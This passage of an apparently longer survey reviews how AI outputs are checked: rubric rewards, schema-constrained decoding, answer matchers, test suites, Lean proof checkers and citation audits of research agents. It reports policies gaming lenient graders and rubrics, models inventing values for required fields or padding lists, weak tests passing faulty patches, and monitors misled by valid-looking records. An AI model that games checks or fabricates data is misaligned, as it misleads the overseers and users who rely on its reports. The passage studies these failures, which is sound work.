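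The results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also varied greatly by judge and subject. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 65.7% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 93.6%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90.3% of comparisons, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 1.2%. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model's creative and other writing. The evidence that rubric training can make answers worse is therefore fairly strong for medicine, conflicting for science, and absent for writing.

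### The case for rubric rewards

Proponents argue that rubrics are better than the alternatives for tasks without an answer key. Anyone can read a rubric, see which criteria an answer met and correct a bad criterion, which is impossible with a reward model's single score. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss.

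Gunjal and colleagues compared policies trained on rubrics with policies trained on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10. The best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so the HealthBench gain may partly reflect grading errors that the policy had learned to trigger. Lenient grading is a much less likely explanation for the GPQA-Diamond gain, since those questions have an answer key. Rubrics also helped judges of every size recognise the better of two answers, and the smallest judges gained most. The best method had the judge read the whole rubric and give one score, instead of using the weighted sum.

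Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on their rubrics and reported a HealthBench score of 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. However, HealthBench is also graded by rubric, and longer answers have more chances to meet its criteria, so some developers now also report a length-adjusted score. On the benchmark's hard questions, the formula in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) deducts almost 16 more points from a 4,000-character answer than from a 2,000-character one.

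Other gains do not depend on longer answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that its policies still beat the original models after scores are corrected for length and style. In *Autorubric* (2026), training a small policy on experts' criteria for following instructions raised its rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 and made its answers 33% shorter. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared, only training on checklists improved a Qwen model on all five benchmarks. In early trials, some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a criterion that required a direct response.

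The most direct evidence comes from human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Machine-learning specialists spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, so Goel and colleagues let the model reason at any length but penalised final plans over a strict length limit.

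## Outputs that fit a schema but hold wrong content

Much AI output goes straight into other software, which can use it only in a fixed layout. Developers specify that layout in a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields and types an output must have. Schemas usually describe JSON, a common text format for data. Software can make a model's output fit a schema almost every time, but the fields may still hold wrong values.

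### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a vocabulary in which every token has a probability. In constrained decoding, software first compiles the schema into a grammar or a similar set of rules, which determine what may come next at each point. Before each choice, it blocks the tokens that would break the rules and rescales the rest:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of all allowed tokens.

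*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) uses a schema for calendar entries in which the duration must be a whole number of at least 1. Suppose a model reaches that field and gives a probability of 0.5 to 30, 0.2 to 180 and 0.3 to the word "thirty". The software blocks the word, and the probabilities of 30 and 180 rise to 0.71 and 0.29. Nothing in the procedure favours the right number over the wrong one. The output can end only when every required field is present, so it will parse unless the model reaches a length limit first.

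In one of Ray's tests, a user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model wrote 180. The date, time and topic below are invented:

| Field | Schema's requirement | Request | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Digits in the pattern 0000-00-00 | 14 May 2026 | 2026-05-14 |
| Start time | Digits in the pattern 00:00 | 10 a.m. | 10:00 |
| Duration in minutes | Whole number, at least 1 | 30 | 180 |
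| Attendee | Any text | Leo | Leo |
| Topic | Any text | Budget | Budget |

Every field is valid, and a calendar program would book three hours. The pattern for times would also accept 99:99. A stricter schema could reject that time or cap the duration, but the right duration depends on the request.

### What happens to content when every record is valid

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, scored validity and content separately for five small models. They completed 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or issuing commands to other software, with and without constraints. These are the results with XGrammar, one of the two constraint systems tested:

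| Model | Valid without constraints (%) | Valid with constraints (%) | Content score without constraints (%) | Content score with constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9 | 100 | 87.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6 | 100 | 77.1 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6 | 100 | 77.7 | 99.1 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9 | 100 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The constraints helped here, mostly by fixing the format. Without them, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices in the receipt task as text, such as "$4.98". When the models could write only numbers, all the values were correct.

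Another task required a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B issued only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted a one-command list. This task accounts for the model's entire remaining shortfall of 5.7 points. Llama-3.2-1B issued both commands and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The content score for commands was partly a form check, because it tested whether each required part was present, not whether the text made sense.

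Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the same limit with tool calls. A scorer compared each call's function and arguments with the expected ones on a test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always produced valid calls without a schema, and adding one left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised validity from 84.5% to 100% but accuracy only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the gain came from calls that had been right in substance but unreadable.

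Ray got worse results with three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models attempted simple puzzles, first with a prompt that asked for JSON and then with an enforced schema. Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in malformed JSON, so for a program that can use only valid records, the share of usable correct answers fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

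That explanation does not work for the calendar test, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid records for all 200 requests whether or not the schema was enforced. Enforcing it cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, only the duration was wrong. Ray does not establish why this field suffered, and tested only one model on the task.

### Long and nested schemas

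Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 are called *ExtractBench*. The earlier one (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of late 2025 on 35 PDFs, using schemas with 12 to 369 fields. Without constrained decoding, 107 of 210 outputs were valid. All 42 attempts at the largest schema, for company financial filings, were invalid.

Sports results had the most deeply nested schema, with six levels. Of the 30 outputs, 27 were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed the content check. This figure understates the records' accuracy, because the scoring could fail a whole list of athletes over its structure even when most of the individual values were right.

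Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the constrained modes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer. Although these modes guarantee valid output, overall validity fell from 51% to 37%, mainly because they support only some schemas. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had previously produced 26 valid outputs, and this accounts for most of the net loss of 30 valid outputs. Content pass rates moved in both directions. GPT-5's rate fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from zero to 32.3% on research papers.

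A record can also be wrong because something is missing. The second benchmark, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), covers 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash, used through a constrained interface, scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those over 50. *ExtractBench* reports that systems failed on long documents mainly by dropping whole entries and rarely by misreading them. A list with 40 of a fund's 1,000 holdings fits the same schema as the full list. Systems that worked through a document in several steps did much better. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 88.1% on long documents, and the best product, which the benchmark's makers own, scored 94.4%.

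### Fields that a model cannot leave blank

Ferguson and colleagues suggest one way constraints could do harm. A model that has trouble with part of a schema can normally skip a field or write that the value is missing. If the software enforces required fields and one of them has no value for "unknown", the model has to put something there.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post. The models could see that the post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not what the replies said, so any description of the reaction was an invention. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 attempts. When the prompt included a JSON schema with a required field for sentiment, GPT-5.5 invented one in all 40. When the schema allowed "insufficient evidence", it never did.

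Even with that option, the nine open-weight models invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of attempts. Usman also enforced the schema during decoding for some of these models, with the option still available, and none of the 203 usable outputs used it for the overall sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. The missing option explains GPT-5.5's behaviour well but not that of the open-weight models, since six of the nine had already invented a reaction in more than 90% of their prose answers.

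The type of field also mattered. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. The customer's mood had to come from a fixed list, and the model filled it in for all 20 records. The customer quote field accepted any text, and there the model always wrote that no quote was available rather than inventing one.

Required list lengths can similarly push models to add wrong entries. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to list items from 558 real documents, such as all the requests in an email. When the schema called for more items than a document contained, the share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% to 55.4%, although the software did not enforce the minimum. In one example, the schema called for three requests from an email that contained only one, and the model added a sentence that asked for nothing and the sign-off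 "Thanks, Alan". About half of the added entries were real text from the document but not the kind of item requested, so they would have passed a check that each entry appears in the source.

### Whether constraints reduce accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* started much of this dispute in 2024, when it found that models reasoned less well under format restrictions, even with schemas with only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Later studies disagree about the cause. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute most of the loss to the request for a format. Across six open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or no accuracy from the request.

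Verma reached nearly the opposite conclusion with school mathematics problems:

| Model | Free text (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

The choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues tested it on harder competition problems, where its score fell 9.1 points when they requested JSON and another 6.5 when they enforced it. Task difficulty may therefore matter, though the studies also used different prompts and schemas.

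*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that a format harms performance when a model has little spare capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both solved about 89% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text. With a long JSON template, Sonnet stayed at 88.7% but Haiku fell to 52.5%. Most of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit the length limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score to 84.0%. However, GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without hitting the limit.

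The size of the schema also mattered. A short schema with a single reasoning field did not hurt Haiku's performance. Fan tested requested formats but not decoding that enforces a grammar. The evidence is also less stable than the main results suggest. When Fan later repeated the test of Sonnet with the long template, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to a change in the provider's service.

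Much of the damage seems to occur when a model has to answer before working through the problem. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the schema had room only for the answer. Ray's puzzles also used an answer-only schema, and the largest losses were in arithmetic. Lee and colleagues let open-weight models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format. Accuracy was significantly higher than with direct formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and lower in 2.

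Constraining a model's output can also change its decision. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) had three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters pick one of ten tools, or "None" if no tool was suitable. Restricting the output to those eleven options made the models better at picking a tool when they needed one. But it reduced correct "None" answers by up to 29.5 points in four of six combinations of model and language, and did not clearly increase them in the other two.

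Constraints therefore tend to help when a model has the right value but writes it in the wrong form, as with the receipt prices. They tend to hurt when a weaker model has to reason, when the schema is long or leaves no room for intermediate steps, and when the right response is to do nothing. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these conditions. Fan's longer schemas, for instance, also had more fields and deeper nesting.

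### When oversight relies on valid records

Judges often return verdicts as structured records, monitors return labels, and agents act through tool calls. More than half of Ray's constrained calendar entries were wrong, but a developer who tracked only validity would have seen a 100% success rate. In Verma's tests, Mistral-7B called a function in 54% of the cases where none was appropriate. If an agent had access to real systems, each of those calls could be a correctly formatted but unwanted action.

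Labels pose the same problem. Suppose a monitor has to mark an agent's activity log as "safe" or "unsafe", but the log breaks off before the agent's last action. Without a third label for incomplete logs, the verdict looks the same as one based on the full log. GPT-5.5 faced the same problem when it had to label the mood of a customer whose call it could not read. Some judges also change their verdicts when the answer format changes, so the schema can affect the result even when the evidence is complete.

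Software that accepts only valid records can also discard honest answers. In Usman's test with required fields, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all 40 times and explained in prose that it lacked the evidence. A program expecting JSON would register 40 errors. Many pipelines retry after such errors, which can make the output worse. When Barali and Paudel returned the validation error to Qwen3.5-9B, the share of padded lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0%.

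*Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined a schema for records meant to let a reviewer reconstruct and challenge a decision. A record passed with all 19 of its explanatory fields empty, because the schema required the fields to exist but set no minimum content. Validation caught 51 of the 164 defects planted in the records, and all 51 were missing fields. The author chose the defects, so this is not an estimate of how many real errors validation would catch.

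Benchmarks for structured output mostly test mathematics, document extraction and tool calls, not judges' verdicts or safety labels. Some also discourage models from reporting that information is missing. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extracting information from images, tells models to fill a required field with the first allowed value or a "#" if they cannot find the information and the schema has no default. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, give credit for correctly leaving a field empty.

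Most of the experiments that isolate the effect of enforcement used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest current models. These studies also tested finished models and did not train a model that was rewarded only if its records were valid. Such training could teach a model to fill in a plausible value where it would otherwise have admitted that it had none.

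## What answer matchers, test suites and proof checkers certify

A valid record can hold a wrong value, so developers who care about the value need to check that it is correct. RLVR relies mainly on answer matchers, test suites and, for formal proofs, proof checkers that go through every step. A pass establishes something different for each of the three, and always something narrower than correctness, though developers often treat it as conclusive.

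### Answer matchers

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key, as text or as a mathematical expression. To find out how often this goes wrong, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 correct answers and rewrote them in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Every rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative, and nobody has to judge individual cases. Xin tested four matchers, two of which are configurations of the same software library, Math-Verify:

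| Matcher | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Comparison as text, then number, then formula | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions that it could not process |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

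Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX configuration. Earlier work had blamed such failures on the difficulty of reading LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. Problems with spaces and punctuation should be much easier to fix. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a model's score on a mathematics benchmark can depend on a setting that papers rarely report. The percentages in the table are not perfectly comparable, because Xin scored each matcher only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle.

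Xin's rewrites contain stray full stops more often than models' own responses do, so these are not error rates in actual use. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied real responses in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and collected 226,000 responses that were in the required format but that a widely used matcher had rejected. Two language models reviewed the rejections and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

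The matcher was wrong in 38.5% of its rejections. It probably rejected a much smaller share of the correct responses, since the rejections came from about a million responses in all. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation. For example, the inequality x > 3 and the interval (3, ∞) describe the same numbers, but a matcher may have no rule that connects them.

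Rule-based matchers accept wrong answers much less often than they reject right ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that the matchers accepted were right, while the matchers accepted 86% to 93% of the right answers on average. On general science questions, where answers contain more words, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

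Xin found one systematic false positive. The matcher that compares answers as text, number and formula accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, so if the key is 1,000,000, it accepts anything within 100 of it. In Xin's tests, it rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Its average false-positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, does not show this threshold. A policy trained on problems with large whole-number answers could get full reward for slightly wrong answers, the kind of fault that stalled learning in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

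A match also depends on the answer key. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as bad training labels. Of these, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

### Test suites

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, uses tests to evaluate agents on 500 real problems in Python projects. An agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, usually a bug report, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark then grades the patch with hidden tests taken from the developers' original fix.

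*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch plausible if it passes the chosen tests, and correct only if it does what the software requires in every situation it has to handle. A test may run the changed line of code without checking what it produced.

One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The new method works only if the password is text, and the original test used only the password "secret". In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added a test with a non-text password, and 25 patches that had passed the original test failed because they did not convert the password to text.

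To find such gaps across the benchmark, Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for relevant code that the existing tests never reached. The model then wrote faulty patches that could still pass, and more tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 failures to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

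Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, got a similar result with a single strong model. Patches by Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 tasks. For each of these patches, a language model then tried to write a new test that the developers' fix would pass and the patch would fail. 291 patches survived, so the new tests overturned about 32% of the passing patches. Ma and colleagues give this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points across all 500 tasks.

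Both studies judge patches against the developers' fix, but a patch can differ from that fix without being wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected their stronger tests and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the original fix. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Some of the patches that Ma and colleagues overturned may also differ from the fix only in behaviour that the bug report left open. Even the password test is debatable, because Yu and colleagues' summary of the task does not mention passwords that are not text.

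A test suite that accepts wrong programs inflates benchmark scores, whether or not it harms a model trained on it. In Zhang's experiment with short Python tasks, such a suite did little measurable harm to the trained model.

### Tests that demand too much

Some of the original tests in SWE-bench Verified are too strict. In one task, a Django date field crashed if someone submitted an extremely large year, and the person who reported the bug asked only for the crash to stop. The hidden test passes only if the code returns exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the same code already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

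Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for over-specified tasks, whose tests reject some reasonable, correct patches. The models read each task's description and tests but not the developers' fix, and a task was flagged only if both concluded that such a patch would fail. On 206 tasks that earlier evidence had already shown to be over-specified or sound, this method caught 89% of the over-specified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It also flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%), although human annotators had screened that benchmark for this problem, and 258 of the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark (35%).

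The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. The gap could mean that the tests reject good patches, or that the flagged tasks are harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed.

Looser tests also accept more wrong patches. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. In most of the cases they inspected, the patch had missed something the original test was right to require. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on how many of the failed patches were correct. If the full 61% were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks.

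Aggarwal and Hu also cite an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working patches. As agents improve, such tasks make up a larger share of their failures, so the last few points on the benchmark may measure how well an agent guesses unstated details. Accepting faulty patches and rejecting working ones do not simply cancel out, because the two errors affect different tasks and agents. Stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 leading agents in the study by Yu and colleagues, and counting the patches that passed looser tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30 in Aggarwal and Hu's.

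### Proofs about programs

A proof can cover every input, including those that no test tries. To explore this, Ma and colleagues built a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks, a precise statement of what the repaired code must do. When Claude Opus 4.8 received the specification, its patches passed the hidden tests on about 95% of tasks, up from 85% without it. Part of the gain came from the specification showing which functions to change, but most of it remained when Ma and colleagues compared the results with those of agents given only the location of the fix.

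When the model had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, it did no better than without one. In a separate test, a panel of language models accepted only 56% of the model's specifications. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of the behaviour the report asked for. Code can satisfy such a specification on every possible input and still contain the bug.

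### What a proof checker accepts

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate theorems into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, verifies that each step of a proof follows from the rules. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that if the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. But a person or a model has to translate the theorem into that statement first, and the kernel does not check whether the statement matches the original theorem.

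Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem. It concerns a continuous function f on a compact set K, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 including both ends. If K is not empty, f reaches a maximum somewhere in K. Small changes in the formal version produce very different claims:

| Version | What it claims | Whether it is true |
|---|---|---|
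| Faithful | If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes, and the proof needs both continuity and compactness |
| False | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | No, because K could be empty and contain no x |
| Trivial | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes, because x can always be y itself |

The trivial version has the same parts as the faithful one, but in a different order. It lets each y have its own x, whereas the faithful version needs a single x that works for every y, so the trivial version does not require a maximum. For example, the function f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies the trivial version, but it has no maximum because there is always a larger number below 1.

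All three versions are well-formed statements. The kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of the trivial version, and the model would get credit for proving the extreme value theorem. A model given the false version will fail however good it is at mathematics. Mistranslations can therefore raise or lower a benchmark score, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found both effects.

### How a file can compile without the theorem

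A Lean file compiles if the software finds no errors in it. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, had language models translate theorems from research papers into Lean and at first accepted any file that compiled. Porto then added a rule or instruction against each fault that turned up, only to find another:

1. The file was empty. This happened with all five files in the first run.
2. A definition was a placeholder. One file defined "congruent number", a concept in number theory, as simply "true".
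3. The file defined the concept correctly but never stated the theorem.
4. A definition contained "sorry", the word that Lean accepts in place of a missing part.
5. The theorem said that two conditions were equivalent, but the file stated only that one implied the other.

Reading the file would reveal most of these faults quickly. Others come from Lean's conventions. Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and it evaluates division by zero as 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, originally asked for a period with no smaller period, but under its definitions no such period could exist.

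Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tools on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the tools also produced a machine-checkable certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample or a proof that the problem's assumptions contradict each other. These totals do not give an error rate because many problems appear in several variants and most warnings are unconfirmed.

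The original mathematical statement can also be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from university textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost necessary context during extraction. An accurate translation of a false statement is still false, so no model could prove it.

The software around the kernel can have bugs. Before version 4.20.0, one Lean command could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal check. Lean's developers have since fixed this bug, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues identified at least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on it. Benchmark developers can avoid such problems by using a corrected version of Lean and confirming which assumptions the finished proof relies on.

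### How often compiling statements are faithful

Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, measured compiling and faithfulness separately. They gave models theorems, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks and asked for the statements in Lean, without proofs. A language model then judged whether each statement that compiled had the same meaning as the original. These are some of the results:

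| Model | Statements that compiled | Compiling statements judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina 7B | 27.3% | 8.4% |
| Goedel 32B | 23.2% | 30.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with its best prompt | 21.7% | 35.9% |
| ATLAS-L 8B | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 48.4% |

A developer who chose the model whose statements compiled most often would pick Kimina, which had the lowest share of faithful statements. Only 2.3% of its attempts both compiled and were faithful, compared with 9.8% for ReForm.

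The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. The judge agreed with human labels on only 75% of statements, so Kimina's true rate could differ noticeably from 8.4%. The translating models were also all fairly small and openly available, and the strongest models would probably do much better. Porto, who used a larger model, judged four of the seven translations that compiled to be faithful, but those four came from the same papers Porto had used to choose the model. Automatic faithfulness tests could replace some of this hand-checking, though they also make mistakes.

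### Which way each check errs

Whether a check tends to pass wrong outputs or reject right ones depends largely on how easily a wrong output can pass. A wrong answer passes an answer matcher only if it matches the key, which rarely happens by chance, but a right answer can fail because it is in a form the matcher's rules do not cover. A wrong program can pass a test suite more easily, because it only has to behave properly on the few inputs tested. Tests become too strict when test writers take the expected results from one particular solution, because other correct solutions may differ in details the task did not specify.

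A proof checker with a sound kernel never accepts a faulty proof, and it accepts any complete, valid proof given enough time and memory. Errors arise when the formal statement differs from the theorem someone meant to prove. If the statement is too weak, an easy proof earns undeserved credit, and if it is false, a correct argument for the original theorem cannot be formalized as a proof of that statement. More computing power or a more careful kernel would fix neither problem.

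Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a check tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones also depends on who built it. Developers' tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, but when a language model wrote new tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the developers' own fix. On MATH-500, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the matcher rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The experiments with planted errors suggest that rejecting right answers, as the rule-based matcher did, is usually the safer error in a training reward.

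## Audits of citations in AI reports and published papers

Reports by AI research agents usually lack the answer key that an answer matcher needs and the formal statement that a proof checker needs, but readers can check each sentence against the sources it cites. Some auditors have done this for thousands of sentences. Others have searched more than 100 million references in published papers for works that do not exist.

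### Working links and unsupported claims

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues applied their link, topic and support checks to reports by 14 models. They drew 130 questions from two public benchmarks. These are the scores of seven of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
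| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All 11 commercial models scored above 94% for links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% for support. The link scores did not predict the support scores. For example, GPT-5 Mini ranked second among the commercial models on links and last on support.

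The three open-weight models produced a cited report for at most 40% of the questions. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on 30 questions rather than all 130. If so, the scores of Pixtral Large, the least successful model, come from five reports.

### How much the score depends on the judge

Strict scoring explains part of these low support scores. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported even if the judge, a language model that the paper does not name, was only uncertain. GPT-5 Mini's score of 39% therefore does not mean that 61% of its claims were false. If a sentence had no link of its own, the researchers scored it against the next link in the passage, which the tested model may not have meant as its source. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

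*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic verifiers on the same cited answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. On a test set with human labels, the most lenient verifier accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones, so many of its rejections were probably wrong. Three of the verifiers also judged the same 300 sentences. Of the citations that one verifier flagged, another accepted 60% to 80%.

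The results also depend on how much of the source the judge reads. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting off the source after a fixed length inflates the share of claims judged unsupported severalfold, because the supporting passage may come after the cutoff. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the 5,000-character limit in their topic check also applied to their support check. If it did, some supported claims may have been marked unsupported.

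Whether partial support counts as a pass makes an even bigger difference to the result. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,649 citations that three AI agents made to real biomedical records. A language model read each record's title and abstract and rated 37.4% of the citations as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it and 15.9% as not supporting it. The same citations would score 84% if partial support counted as a pass and 37% if it did not. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found a similar group of partly supported claims when models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims, depending on the model, but quotations that gave no support were rare.

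Other audits also report substantial shares of unsupported claims. Haque and colleagues examined investment reports from four AI systems and found that the cited source supported 53% to 86% of claims. Another 3% to 13% had links that they could not check. Numerical claims had less support than descriptive ones in all four systems. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the attached citation supported only 30% to 46% of claims in chatbot answers. Other pages cited in the same answer supported many of the rest, but a reader following the links would have had trouble finding that support.

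Results can also differ widely depending on whether researchers count statements or whole responses. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which 50% to 90% of responses by seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The share of responses that are not fully supported will usually be higher than the share of unsupported statements, because a single unsupported statement puts the whole response in that category.

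These studies leave little doubt that agents' citations fail support checks much more often than link checks, but their percentages are not comparable with one another. They also mostly cover models that now have successors. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) tested seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for a subtler fault. It looked for conclusions that the cited documents supported in part but that went further than the evidence.

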